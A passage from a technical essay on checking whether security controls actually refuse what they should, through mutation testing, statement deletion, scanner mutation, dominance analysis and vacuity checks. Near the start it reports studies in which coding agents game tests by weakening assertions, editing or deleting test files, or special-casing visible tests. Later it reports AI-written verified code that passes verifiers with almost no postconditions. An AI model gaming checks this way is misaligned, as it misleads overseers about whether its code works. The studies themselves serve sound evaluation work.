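*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI-written tests leave out. Four models wrote 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions. Nearly a fifth of the tests didn't run successfully. Those that ran concentrated on normal use. They used both "true" and "false" in over 93% of the cases where that was relevant, but used a null value in only 34.8%, an empty one in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. They were weakest on exception handlers, the code that runs when something goes wrong, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

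Several of the inert controls in earlier sections failed in these places. GnuTLS mishandled an error inside a check, and Osmosis accepted an empty list of checks. But the functions in the study were general Java code, and Shi and colleagues note that tests written by people have long had the same bias towards normal use.

An agent can also make a test pass without making the code right. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. The agent can tamper with the test, for example by weakening an assertion, changing the expected output or marking the test to be skipped. It can also write code that handles only the inputs in the visible tests. A permission check written this way could refuse the one user name that the test tries and admit everyone else, so it would pass a proper negative test despite being nearly useless.

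*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this behaviour, found that all three commercial agents it tested gamed the tests at least occasionally. Only one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, deleted or modified the test file. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones gamed the tests less. The researchers couldn't rule out that the behaviour had moved to harder tasks, and *SpecBench* (2026) gives that possibility some support. It set agents 30 large programming tasks, from small parsers to operating-system kernels, and showed them one set of tests while withholding another. The agents passed the visible tests, but the gap between their scores on the two sets grew with task complexity.

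There is also evidence in the agents' favour. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker* (2026) compared tests written by Claude with tests written by people and found that Claude's were not weaker. It also cites a 2026 experiment on real Python bugs in which a model's tests detected 69% of the faults, against 17.2% for the existing human-written tests, though the model had the advantage of seeing the bug report and the fix. Other work cited in the paper found that models' tests often record what the code does rather than what it should do, with fewer than half of the expected results correct.

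The difference between those results probably depends largely on the information the model has. A model with a description of the fault can write a test that fails because of it, but a model with only the source code of an inert control needs other information, such as a written access policy, to determine whom the control should refuse. Negative tests that someone else writes, and that the agent can't see or edit, would also make it harder for the agent to pass without building the control.

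## Deleting the check to see whether any test fails

To find out whether its tests would fail if a security control did nothing, a team can disable the control, for instance by deleting the line that refuses a request, and run the tests again. If they all still pass, they are not good evidence that the control works. Mutation testing automates this experiment and repeats it across a whole program.

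### How mutation testing works

A mutation testing tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant is killed if any test fails and survives if every test passes. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants killed.

The `may_delete` function from earlier starts with `allowed = False` and sets `allowed = True` only if `user.is_admin and user.company == invoice.company`. The same three tests check that it allows an administrator from the invoice's company (test 1) and refuses an ordinary employee of that company (test 2) and an administrator from another company (test 3). The table shows the test results for four mutants.

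| Change | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `and` becomes `or` | passes | fails | fails |
| `==` becomes `!=` | fails | passes | fails |
| `allowed = False` becomes `allowed = True` | passes | fails | fails |
| the company condition disappears | passes | passes | fails |

Test 1 alone gives full statement coverage but kills only one of the four mutants. Tests 1 and 2 together kill three. The surviving mutant lets any administrator delete any company's invoices, so the missing test is one that checks that an administrator can't delete another company's invoice.

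Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. For example, if `allowed` is always false when the program reaches `allowed = True`, changing that line to `allowed = not allowed` has no effect. These equivalent mutants lower the score without revealing anything about the tests, and no program can recognize all of them, so someone has to read the surviving mutants. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) gives this as one of two reasons why few teams used mutation testing. The other is the computing time needed to rerun the tests for every mutant.

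Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward introduced the method to a wide audience in 1978. It assumes that programmers mostly make small mistakes, and that tests able to catch these will also catch most of the complicated ones. In 2014, René Just and colleagues tested this assumption on 357 real faults from five applications. According to Hill's summary, test suites that killed more mutants also found more real faults, even after the researchers allowed for coverage. Of the faults, 73% were coupled to common kinds of mutant, which roughly means that tests good enough to expose the fault also killed mutants that other tests missed. But 17% were coupled to no mutant. A high mutation score is therefore better evidence than high coverage, but it leaves out a sizeable group of real mistakes.

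### Emptying a whole function

An inert control does nothing, so the most relevant mutant is one with the control's code removed. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner built a tool that removes the entire body of one Java method at a time. If the tests run a method but still all pass when its body is removed, the method is "pseudo-tested". This approach needs far fewer mutants than ordinary mutation testing, and fewer of them are equivalent to the original program.

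Across the 14 open-source projects the researchers studied, an average of 11.41% of the methods covered by unit tests, which exercise small pieces of code, were pseudo-tested. For system tests, which run a whole application and usually compare only the end result, the average was 35.48%. In one project it was 71%.

Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, repeated the experiment on 21 Java projects. They found pseudo-tested methods in every project. In total, 2,540 of 28,808 methods (9%) were pseudo-tested, and the share per project ranged from 1% to 46%.

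One of these methods was `prepareSocket`, in Amazon's toolkit for programmers who use its cloud services. It sets which versions of the TLS protocol an encrypted connection may use. Its tests replaced the connection with a stand-in and put the assertion inside the stand-in's function for setting those versions. When the tool emptied `prepareSocket`, nothing called that function, so the assertion never ran and the tests passed. The researchers moved the assertion to after the call to `prepareSocket`, and Amazon's developers accepted the change.

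Another was in AuthZForce, an engine that decides whether to grant access requests. The method raises an error if a function receives fewer than two arguments. Six tests ran it, but always with enough arguments, so all six still passed with the check deleted. Two ordinary mutants of the same method did make tests fail, because they caused the check to reject valid calls.

Most pseudo-tested methods are harmless. Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 of them with the lead developers of three projects, who thought only 30 deserved more testing. The rest included debugging aids, generated code and methods too simple to be worth testing. But AuthZForce's developers wanted better tests for methods that check preconditions, even simple ones. Niedermayr and colleagues had put validation methods in their "low" severity group, for methods that "do not significantly influence the program execution".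 That describes a validator fairly in normal use, but it is a poor way to set security priorities, because a security control matters when someone sends abnormal input.

The published rates probably understate the problem for permission checks. For a method that returns true or false, both tools try one mutant that always returns true and one that always returns false, and they count the method as tested if the tests catch either. With only test 1, `may_delete` would count as tested because the test catches the always-false mutant, which denies the administrator, but the always-true mutant, which allows everyone, would go undetected. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) classifies such methods separately as "partially-tested". A team using these tools to find inert permission checks should also review the methods in that category.

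### Deleting a single statement

A method can have well-tested results and still contain a refusal that no test depends on. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2024), in *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, deleted one statement at a time in 27 Java projects and found 722 statements that the tests ran but didn't need, about 1.4% of all the statements the tests ran. Emptying whole methods would have missed 350 of the 722 (48%), because they were in methods where emptying the body made a test fail.

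One was in Apache Commons Codec, a widely used library for converting data between formats. Java programs often refuse bad input with a `throw` statement, which raises an error. The library's test for malformed input looked roughly like this:

```java
try {
    codec.decode(malformedInput);
} catch (Exception e) {
    assertTrue(e instanceof DecoderException);
}
```

If `decode` throws an error, the test's `catch` block checks that the error is the right type. If somebody deletes the `throw`, `decode` returns normally, the `catch` block never runs, and this negative test passes even though nothing was refused. Adding an unconditional failure right after the call to `decode` would fix the test.

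With its default settings, PIT, a popular Java mutation tool, made only 82 mutants for the 1,997 `throw` statements in these projects. A team could therefore have a high PIT score even though hardly any of its refusals had been deleted to see whether a test fails.

Statement deletion can also catch cases that checked coverage misses. Checked coverage traces back from each assertion to the code that influenced it, so it counts a guard as checked if valid input passed through it on the way to the result. *Where Tests Fall Short* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2026) gives the example of a function that builds an XML tag and rejects empty names. Its only test uses a valid name. Checked coverage includes the guard, but the test still passes when the guard is deleted.

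The same study compared the two methods on 30 Java classes from six projects. Deletion took a median of 19.9 seconds per class, while checked coverage took 273.2 seconds. The code that deletion flagged also had much weaker tests, with a median mutation score of 0.32 compared with 0.76. The sample is small, but deletion looks like the better first step for finding refusals that no test protects.

### Mutants based on security mistakes

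General-purpose operators swap symbols and change numbers, which seldom produces anything like a vulnerability. So in 2017 Thomas Loise and colleagues designed 15 operators that imitate security mistakes in Java programs. Hill cites their finding that general-purpose operators were unlikely to introduce comparable vulnerabilities.

Testers can also mutate access rules that are kept outside the program. Evan Martin and Tao Xie did this in 2007 for policies written in XACML, a language for describing who may do what. Each test is a request with an expected answer, and a mutant might change a rule from "deny" to "permit". If the mutant still passes every test, no test request depends on that rule. Tejeddine Mouelhi and colleagues applied similar mutations to the access rules of whole Java applications.

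A policy engine can return the right decision for every request while the application never calls it or ignores its denials. In both cases, tests that send requests straight to the engine would kill the mutants, but tests that act as a user of the application would not, so the user-level tests give better evidence about the attack path.

### Deleting all 112 refusals in one verifier

In August 2026, after repairing the verifier that D'Erme had fooled, Hill applied statement deletion to it to find out how many of its refusals any test had ever depended on. The verifier refuses a bundle by adding a reason to a list of failures, and it accepts the bundle if the list is empty. In simplified form, one refusal and its mutant look like this:

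```python
# original
if declared != recomputed:
    failures.append("summary mismatch")

# mutant
if declared != recomputed:
    pass        # do nothing
```

The experiment worked as follows:

1. A script found every statement that adds a failure to the list. There were 112.
2. It replaced one of them with `pass`.
3. It ran the project's 114 unit tests.
4. If these passed, it checked that the verifier still accepted a valid bundle and still refused each of 16 bundles that Hill had tampered with.
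5. It counted the deletion as caught if anything in steps 3 and 4 went wrong, then restored the statement and moved on to the next.

The script caught 37 deletions, a score of 0.330. Anyone could have deleted any one of the other 75 refusals without a test failing.

Without the unit tests, the 16 tampered bundles did even worse, catching only 10 of the 112 deletions. Hill had added them to the automatic build to prove that the verifier could refuse. They could have caught 16 at most, because deleting a refusal lets a tampered bundle through only if nothing else in the program refuses it, so each bundle can protect at most one refusal. A collection with one sample per imagined attack will therefore fall behind as the program gains refusals.

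Hill had also found four new ways to forge a bundle by hand. One wrote the headline numbers as text, which the verifier didn't compare with anything. Another changed the capitalization of severity labels so that failed security tests didn't count. A third deleted identifying values that the verifier would have rejected if they had been wrong. These three got around refusals of a type that could be deleted without any test failing, so the experiment pointed to the right areas. The fourth deleted a check from the bundle's own list. The verifier had no refusal for that, so the script had nothing to delete.

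Hill fixed all four forgeries the audit found, added a test for each fix, and then measured again.

| Version | Refusals | Deletions caught | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the fixes | 112 | 37 | 0.330 |
| After fixing the four forgeries | 119 | 39 | 0.328 |
| After adding 75 tests for untested refusals | 119 | 112 | 0.941 |
| Later version | 143 | 143 | 1.000 |

The fixes blocked the forgeries but left the rest of the verifier as poorly tested as before. The tests and samples still caught the deletion of 37 of the original 112 refusals, and caught the deletion of only two of the seven refusals that the fixes added.

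Hill then wrote one test for each of the 75 refusals that had survived at the start. Each test submits a bundle with a particular defect and requires the exact list of reasons for refusing it, so an unrelated refusal can't make the test pass. This raised the score to 0.941. Hill points out that much of the gain was bound to happen, because the new tests were designed to fail when these statements were deleted. Fixing four bugs is also much less work than writing 75 tests, so the table isn't a fair comparison of the two approaches.

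The score kept falling afterwards when the verifier gained refusals, once from 1.000 to 0.972 after a new feature added twelve. The new refusals had been added without tests, though the old tests all still worked. The automatic build now fails if the score is below 0.99. A full run took less than six minutes on 143 refusals, excluding three that Hill judged no bundle could trigger, so the check is practical for a program of that size.

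The verifier was still insecure despite a perfect score. D'Erme found that it accepted a bundle in which a link to a file elsewhere on the computer had replaced an evidence file. The hash matched because the linked file had the right contents, and nobody had written a check to reject links that lead outside the bundle.

Hill studied only one program, and wrote the verifier, the tests, the deletion script and the paper. The script also recognizes only one form of refusal and misses six places where the verifier rejects input in another way. The proportion of untested refusals in other software could be very different. The finding that bug-by-bug fixes didn't improve the score seems most likely to carry over, because a test for a known hole need not exercise the other refusals.

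### Seven measurements that measured nothing

Mutation testing can also pass without checking anything. After the four forgeries were fixed, Hill's first run reported that the tests had caught all 119 deletions, because two tests were already failing before the script deleted anything and the script counted any failure as a caught deletion. PIT prevents this by starting only if all tests pass on the unchanged program, and Hill's script now does the same.

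Hill lists six other occasions when a tool or an edit reported success without doing its job:

- All 16 tampered bundles appeared to be refused, but the verifier had failed to start each time.
- The same thing happened months later because of a wrong path. This time Hill also ran a valid bundle, and its rejection exposed the mistake.
- A script for finding vacuous passes tried to edit a file under the wrong name. It then tested the unaltered bundle, which passed.
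- A demonstration of a supposed fifth forgery ran on an old copy of the code. It no longer applied to the current version.
- A search-and-replace command in the paper's text found nothing to replace. It reported no error, and the old results stayed in the abstract.
- A build step downloaded other projects so that more tests could run, but the tests looked for them in the wrong folder and skipped themselves.

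Four of the seven failures were in tools Hill had built to detect this problem. Running a valid bundle alongside the tampered ones takes almost no effort and would have exposed the first two failures at once. Testing a measuring tool requires at least one input it should accept and one it should reject.

The number of refusals can also shrink unnoticed. Hill showed that moving four of them into a shared function would reduce the count by three without changing the verifier's behaviour. One deletion would then disable all four, and because that deletion would be easy to catch, the score could rise while the tests protected less. The script now stops if it doesn't find the expected number of refusals. Jeon's repaired release gate has a similar weakness and would benefit from the same rule.

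### Changing what a scanner reads

Many security controls are scanners that read code or files and report problems. A company that buys one often can't change the scanner's program, but it can change the input. The tester plants a known fault in the input to create a mutant, and the scanner "kills" the mutant if it reports the fault.

In 2022, Amit Seal Ami and colleagues used a system called MASC to test tools that search programs for misused cryptography. MASC rewrote known mistakes in many different ways and planted them in 13 Android apps and four parts of a server program, producing 20,303 mutants. The researchers ran nine detectors on these mutants and found 19 previously undocumented flaws in the detectors. For example, CryptoGuard reported the use of an obsolete cipher when its name was written as "DES" but not when it was written as "des".

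Some of the flaws appeared in several detectors, for a total of 76 instances. Plain examples of the same mistakes would have revealed only 31 of these, and finding the other 45 required the rewritten versions. A vendor that tests its scanner only on textbook examples could easily miss more than half of such gaps.

While investigating why so many mutants had gone unreported, the researchers also found that CryptoGuard had analysed only 871 of 2,515 Android mutants because it couldn't handle apps whose code was split across several files. It also skipped code whose package name contained "android." or ended in "android", which excluded apps such as LastPass and LinkedIn. A developer who saw no warnings would have had no reason to suspect that the scanner hadn't analysed the code.

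*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested scanners that look for passwords and access keys left in source code. These scanners compare text with a list of patterns, one for each type of key. Their developers usually test a pattern with one or two sample keys in quotation marks. Mishra generated keys from the patterns and placed them in 12 different settings, such as a web address, a configuration file or a function call.

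The main subject was a scanner Mishra had written. In ten of the settings, the right rule recognized at least 99.76% of the keys. But five of the 24 rules tested allow a key to end in a hyphen, and for keys that did, the rate fell to 52%. The patterns required the key to end at a boundary between a letter, digit or underscore and some other character, and there is no such boundary between a hyphen and a quotation mark.

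Two of the rules never recognized a key that ended in a hyphen. A general-purpose rule still raised a less serious warning for such keys to Google's cloud, but there was no warning for those to the email service SendGrid. If the last character is random, this affects one SendGrid key in 64. A test with two sample keys can easily miss that, but it is common enough to matter to a large company.

Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, had a different fault. Most of its patterns accept only certain characters after a key, and these don't include commas or closing brackets. When a program passed a key directly to a function, Gitleaks therefore missed six of the nine key types it normally detects. A third scanner, TruffleHog, had neither problem but recognized only six of the ten key types when they appeared alone. Mishra doesn't rank the three scanners, because ten key types are too few to compare them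 meaningfully.

The study itself produced a vacuous pass. An early version stored each key in a variable named `SECRET`, which triggered a general rule in the scanner, so every key seemed to be detected even when its own rule had failed. Mishra noticed the failures only after choosing a neutral name and recording which rule had fired. Repeating the whole experiment after the first attempted fix also showed that it solved the hyphen problem but stopped two rules from recognizing keys followed directly by a hyphen, which they had handled before.

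Researchers have started to test language models in the same way. In 2026 Kevin Delcourt and colleagues planted defects in software design diagrams and asked models to review them. Hill reports that the models noticed an average of 82.4% of the defects across six configurations. A team that relies on a model to approve or refuse an agent's actions could plant forbidden actions and measure how many the model approves. This would test only the model's judgement, and the program around the model could still ignore its decision.

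### Mutation testing at Google and Meta

Running every possible mutant would be too slow for a large company, and few programmers would read the results. So Google's tool, which Goran Petrović and Marko Ivanković described in 2018, ignores "arid" code, such as logging, where a surviving mutant rarely matters. According to *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, Google's developers also remove blocks of statements, and they have found this to be one of the most useful kinds of mutant.

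Choosing what to ignore takes some care when testing security. Logging usually doesn't affect a program's results, but a break-in alarm may depend on it. If the tool treats all logging as arid, no mutant will reveal that the tests don't check for a missing security log.

Meta uses language models to write both the mutants and the tests. Foster, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that starts from a concern stated in ordinary language, such as a risk to users' privacy. It works in four steps:

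1. A model writes a faulty version of some existing code that would cause the kind of harm described.
2. The system runs the existing tests and keeps the mutant only if they all pass.
3. A model judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original, in which case the system discards it.
4. A model writes a new test, which the system keeps only if it passes on the original code and fails on the mutant.

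Meta applied this to 10,795 classes from its Android apps and other platforms, producing 9,095 mutants and 571 tests. In trials, engineers who work on Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests they saw and judged 36% relevant to privacy. The rest of the accepted tests were useful for other reasons, such as covering code that no test had run.

This makes it easy to create the realistic mutants that Loise and colleagues had to design by hand. But the rule in step 4 limits the system to controls that already work. If a privacy check is inert, a proper negative test fails on the original code, and the system discards that test. The rule makes sense for Meta's aim, which was to stop future changes from breaking its software. A team looking for existing inert controls would want to read the discarded tests, although many of them probably failed because the tests themselves were wrong.

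### When the mutant dies but the control is inert

A killed mutant proves that at least one test fails when the control is removed, but not that an attacker would ever encounter the control. In the Flask example, the test that calls the page by name would fail if someone deleted the redirect from `login_required`. That failure kills the mutant and produces a perfect score, even though browser requests never reach the redirect.

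This method would also have given false reassurance about the Next.js bypass. Deleting the login check from a site's middleware lets a logged-out visitor in, so an ordinary test fails, even if outsiders can already skip the middleware by sending a header. Running a mutation tool on an unoptimized build also can't show that the compiler removes the check from the release build.

Some of these cases show up when tests enter the system the way an attacker would. For example, a test that requests the Flask page by its address fails on the original program, before the tool has made any mutants. Mutation testing is therefore most useful once a team has such tests. It can then show which refusals those tests depend on.

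When a mutant survives, either the tests are too weak to detect the loss of a working control, or the control was already inert and deleting it changed nothing. In Apple's "goto fail" code, deleting the signature comparison would not have made any test fail, because the program never reached it. A programmer who responded by writing a test with a forged signature would have found the bug. However, the statement-deletion and pseudo-tested-method tools mutate only code that the tests run, so they would have skipped the comparison, and the programmer would have had to notice in the coverage report that it never ran.

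These tools can't find a missing check, because there is no code for them to delete. Microsoft's mail service, for example, had no statement that compared the type of signing key with the type of account. Planting bad input can reveal a missing check, but only if someone thinks of the right input.

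## Proving from the code that every path passes through the check

Each test runs a program along one path, and an attacker needs only one path that nobody tested. Static analysis examines the code without running it, so it can in principle cover every path. Unlike statement deletion, it can also find a path with no check.

The goal of making every access pass through a check predates the tools for proving it from code. In 1972 James Anderson, in a planning study for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that allows or denies every attempt by a program to use data. Nobody should be able to tamper with it, the system should invoke it every time, and it should be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included complete mediation among their principles for secure design, meaning that every access to a protected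 resource passes through the check. They were wary of programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the user's rights may have changed since.

### Dominance

Complete mediation can be stated as a property of a program's control-flow graph, in which each node is a step and arrows lead to the steps that can come next. A check C dominates an action A if every path from the program's entry to A passes through C. If A is still reachable after C is deleted from the graph, some path bypasses the check.

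Suppose an invoicing program skips its permission check when it retries an earlier deletion:

```
entry → R → C → A      R: is this a retry?
        R → A          C: permission check
                       A: delete the invoice
```

With C gone, the path entry → R → A remains, so C doesn't dominate A. Tools usually calculate this for all nodes together. The dominators of a node n are n itself and every node that dominates all of n's immediate predecessors p:

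```
Dom(n) = {n} ∪ ⋂ Dom(p)
```

In the example, Dom(R) is {entry, R} and Dom(C) is {entry, R, C}. Both R and C have an arrow to A, so Dom(A) is A plus what those two sets share, which gives {entry, R, A} and leaves out C. If a program has different checks for customers and for staff, neither check alone dominates the action, and a tool has to delete all the acceptable checks at once before it looks for a remaining path.

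Dominance is necessary for one check to protect an action, but it isn't sufficient:

```python
def delete_page(user, invoice):
    allowed = may_delete(user, invoice)    # C
    if not allowed:
        log("refused")
    remove(invoice)                        # A
```

Every path to `remove` passes through `may_delete`, so C dominates A. But the programmer forgot to write `return` after the log line, so the program deletes the invoice whatever `may_delete` answers. A stricter test catches this by removing the arrow that the program follows when `allowed` is true and checking whether A is still reachable. In this code, A is still reachable through the log line, so the action doesn't depend on the verdict. *Detecting Missing-Check Bugs via Semantic- and Context-Aware Criticalness and Constraints Inferences* (Lu, Pakki and Wu, 2019) includes part of this test in its definition of a security check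 as a conditional statement with at least two branches, so a call whose answer no code branches on would not count.

Even the stricter test can pass wrongly if later code overwrites `allowed`, as happened in OpenSSL's strict mode, or if the program checks one invoice and deletes another.

Even in the correct version of Apple's "goto fail" code, a failed hashing step jumps past the signature comparison to the shared exit. This is harmless because `err` then holds an error, but a tool that checks only the control-flow graph would flag both the correct and the broken code. To distinguish them, the tool has to track the value of `err` along each path. The number of paths can double with every branch, so most tools approximate, which leads to some false alarms or some missed faults.

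### Security hooks in the Linux kernel

Researchers have tried these ideas on Linux for more than twenty years. Linux Security Modules (LSM) is a framework that lets an add-on such as SELinux block operations inside the kernel. Kernel developers insert hooks, which call the add-on to check whether an operation is allowed.

LSM puts its hooks next to the sensitive operations themselves. If it instead checked each system call (a program's request to the kernel), it would be easy to confirm that every sensitive operation is checked, because they all start there, but an attacker might swap the file between the check and the operation. LSM's placement avoids this but leaves no single place to inspect. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, considered it impractical to verify so many low-level checks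 by hand.

The same three researchers at IBM tried static analysis first. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, used a tool that adds labels, called type qualifiers, to the types of a program's variables. It works much like a compiler that rejects text where a number belongs:

1. A variable that refers to a sensitive object, such as a file, starts with the label "unchecked".
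2. A hook that authorizes the object changes the label to "checked".
3. Functions that operate on such objects accept only "checked" ones.
4. If an "unchecked" object can reach one of these functions, the tool reports a type error.

With some additional analysis by the gcc compiler, this was enough to verify complete mediation for operations on key kernel data structures. It also revealed potential vulnerabilities, one of which proved exploitable. The kernel authorized an open file, then looked the file up again by its number before locking it. In between, another part of the attacker's program could make the number refer to a different file. The hook ran, and a refusal would have blocked the operation, but the file it checked was not the one the kernel locked.

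A "checked" label doesn't record which permission the hook checked, and permission to read a file shouldn't be enough to write to it. Working out the right permission from the code alone is hard, so Edwards and colleagues traced a running kernel, modifying Linux 2.4.16 to log system calls, hook decisions and operations on sensitive objects. They assumed that most hooks were in the right place, so an inconsistency was probably a mistake. One of their rules is that an operation must require the same permissions whichever path the kernel takes to it, provided the system call and its inputs are the same.

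In the `read` system call, for example, every operation on the file had read permission, but one operation on its parent directory had no authorization. The kernel was looking at the directory to decide whether to send a signal, and someone has to judge whether that unchecked access matters. The traces led to three bugs in the file system, since fixed, and to one further anomaly that, according to Edwards and colleagues, caused significant discussion.

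Traces cover only the code that ran, so, like tests, they can miss a path that skips the check. Static analysis covers paths that nobody ran but raises more false alarms. A search for inconsistencies misses a check that every path omits, because no path looks unusual.

Later projects automated more of the work. In 2005 Vinod Ganapathy and colleagues built a tool that proposed where hooks should go by matching the operations each hook authorizes to the operations each kernel function performs. In 2008 AutoISES, by Lin Tan and colleagues, inferred the rules from the kernel code. If the code nearly always calls a certain check before it accesses certain data, AutoISES treats that as a rule and reports the exceptions.

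*PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) analysed Linux 4.18.5, which had 190 LSM hooks as well as ordinary file permissions and 38 "capabilities" that divide up an administrator's powers. For each privileged function, PeX examines all the paths it can find to that function and looks for missing, inconsistent or redundant checks. It raised 2,088 warnings, which revealed 36 new errors, so finding each error meant reading dozens of warnings. Kernel developers confirmed 14 of the errors. A fuzzer can shorten this work if the tool puts an assertion on each suspicious path, because each alarm then comes with an input that reproduces it.

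Lu and colleagues looked for missing checks of every kind, not just permission checks, by comparing how similar pieces of kernel code treat similar variables. They found 278 new bugs in Linux 4.20, and the maintainers accepted patches for 151. Most of the bugs are missing controls rather than controls that exist but never execute, but they show that gaps remain even in code that many experts read.

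### Web applications

A kernel has a fairly stable list of sensitive objects, but in a web application the objects to protect depend on the business, and often nobody has written the policy down.

Two projects from 2011 inferred the access policy from the application. Fangqi Sun and colleagues built a tool that worked out which pages each kind of user could reach by following links. If only administrators had a link to a page, the tool assumed that the page was for administrators and checked whether an ordinary user could open it by typing the address. RoleCast, by Sooel Son and colleagues, grouped files that seemed to serve the same kind of user and reported any file that changed the database without the check common to the rest of its group. Both methods would be unreliable for an application that applies the wrong policy consistently.

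CodeQL, GitHub's tool for searching code, has a query for checks that a visitor can skip. GitHub's *User-controlled bypass of sensitive method* describes how it flags Java code in which data from the user decides whether login code runs. In simplified form, its example looks like this:

```java
boolean logIn(String user, String password, Cookie cookie) {
    if (cookie.getValue() == "false")
        return passwordIsCorrect(user, password);
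    return true;
}
```

The cookie is supposed to record whether the visitor is already an administrator, but visitors can edit their own cookies, so anyone can avoid the password check. The example is worse than its explanation suggests, because in Java `==` tests whether two strings are the same object in memory, and a string that has just arrived in a request is a new object. The comparison would normally be false for every visitor, so the password check would never run.

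The Next.js middleware bypass had the same structure, with a request header in place of the cookie. A similar query for JavaScript could have found it only if the query treated middleware as sensitive code. GitHub rates the query as medium precision and leaves it out of CodeQL's default set, so teams that don't choose an extended set don't run it.

Language models can help with the unwritten policy by guessing from names, comments and neighbouring code who is supposed to use a function. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find logic bugs, where software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. The simplest methods worked best. Authorization gaps are typical logic bugs, but the paper's comparison covered logic bugs in general and gives no separate detection rate for them. A model that reads the code and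 reports nothing also hasn't proved that every path is safe, so it would make sense to have a model propose the rule ("only the owner may open an invoice") and then use path analysis to check it everywhere.

### Where the graph differs from the running system

A proof of dominance covers only the paths in the graph. If the running system has a path that the graph lacks, an attacker may be able to bypass the check even if the proof is correct.

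Dynamic dispatch, where a program chooses at run time which function to call, is a common cause of errors in this analysis. Zhang, Shen and colleagues give the example of writing to a file, where the kernel follows a pointer in the file's data to a function that depends on the type of file. A tool that assumes too few possible functions will miss paths, and one that assumes too many will raise false alarms about paths that can't occur. PeX narrows the list based on how the kernel organizes its interfaces. Lu and colleagues report that their own method cut the number of candidates by a further 93%.

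Annotations cause a similar problem. A Java program that uses `@PreAuthorize` contains no call to a permission check, so the tool has to model how Spring adds one, including the lookup failures described earlier.

Framework configuration can change where paths begin. In the swapped Flask example, an analysis that starts from the name `secret_page` finds the login wrapper in front of the view and reports that the wrapper dominates it. The same analysis finds the view without the wrapper if it starts from the address table, and only that starting point matches how a browser request reaches the view. Next.js matching rules and Spring settings files pose the same problem, because they determine which checks run for which addresses and may differ between test and production.

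In a system made of several services, one service may check the login while another deletes the invoice, and each has its own graph. Proving mediation for the whole system requires joining the graphs and showing that the deleting service accepts requests only from the checking one. That restriction can depend on a network rule, which may itself have no effect, as with a Kubernetes network policy that has no plugin to enforce it.

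A proof from source code also assumes that the compiler keeps the check.

### Proofs that are true for an empty reason

Formal verification goes further than path search by proving that a program, or a model of one, satisfies a written specification for every input the specification covers. Such a proof can be vacuous, like the trivially true formulas that Beer and colleagues found at IBM.

Take the rule "whenever a deletion happens, an administrator asked for it". Logicians write it as G(delete → admin), where G means "at every moment". A verifier can check the rule for vacuity as follows:

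1. Prove the original rule on the model.
2. Replace `admin` with "false". The rule becomes G(delete → false), which means that no deletion ever happens.
3. Try to prove this stronger rule.
4. If the proof succeeds, the original rule was true only because the model contains no deletions.

The rule would still hold even if the permission check were missing. Perhaps the person who built the model left out the delete button, or the check refuses everyone.

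Beer and colleagues could do this only for a restricted class of formulas. Hill notes that Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method to CTL*, a much more expressive logic. In a later survey, Kupferman argued that vacuity and coverage in model checking "are essentially the same", because both checks repeat the verification after a deliberate change. A vacuity check changes the property, while a coverage check changes the system, much as mutation testing does.

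Tools that verify ordinary code have a similar problem with assumptions. Kani, an open-source verifier for Rust, builds on CBMC, a verifier for C. A programmer writes a proof harness, in which variables can take any value that the stated assumptions allow:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn other_company_cannot_delete() {
    let user: User = kani::any();
    let invoice: Invoice = kani::any();
    kani::assume(user.company != invoice.company);
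    kani::assume(user.can_see(&invoice));
    kani::cover!();
    assert!(!may_delete(&user, &invoice));
}
```

If `can_see` is true only for people in the invoice's own company, no user satisfies both assumptions, and the assertion holds whatever `may_delete` does. The `cover` line checks whether any input gets past both assumptions, and here none does. CBMC can also search for inputs that reach a chosen point in the code.

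Programmers can easily write such a contradiction by accident, because they add assumptions to get rid of false alarms. By default, an unsatisfied `cover` line doesn't make Kani's verification fail, so a build that checks only the overall result would still pass. The team has to read the `cover` result or make it block the build.

A cover check wouldn't catch an assumption that is merely too narrow. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written code with proofs in the language Lean, gives an example from OpenAI's o4-mini model. A function took a number k, which could be as large as the number of distinct elements in a list, but the model's precondition required k to be strictly smaller. Many inputs satisfy that precondition, so a cover check would succeed, but the proof would leave out the valid case where the two numbers are equal. An attacker would look for such a case in a security control.

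### What "verified" means for AI-written code

If a model writes the specification as well as the code and the proof, it can satisfy the verifier by specifying very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured this in programs written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer states what a function must achieve in an `ensures` clause, or postcondition. Without one, Dafny still proves that the program terminates and doesn't, for example, read past the end of an array, but it has no stated result to prove.

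One study used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method for generating verified code on three sets of simple programming tasks. It counted how many accepted programs had a postcondition, and how many of those postconditions referred to a function or condition defined in the separate specification.

| Task set | Verifier accepts | Has a postcondition | Refers to the specification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
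| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The last two columns are shares of the accepted programs. About 95% of those programs had no postcondition, so someone who saw only the 99.1% might wrongly think that nearly all the programs were proved correct.

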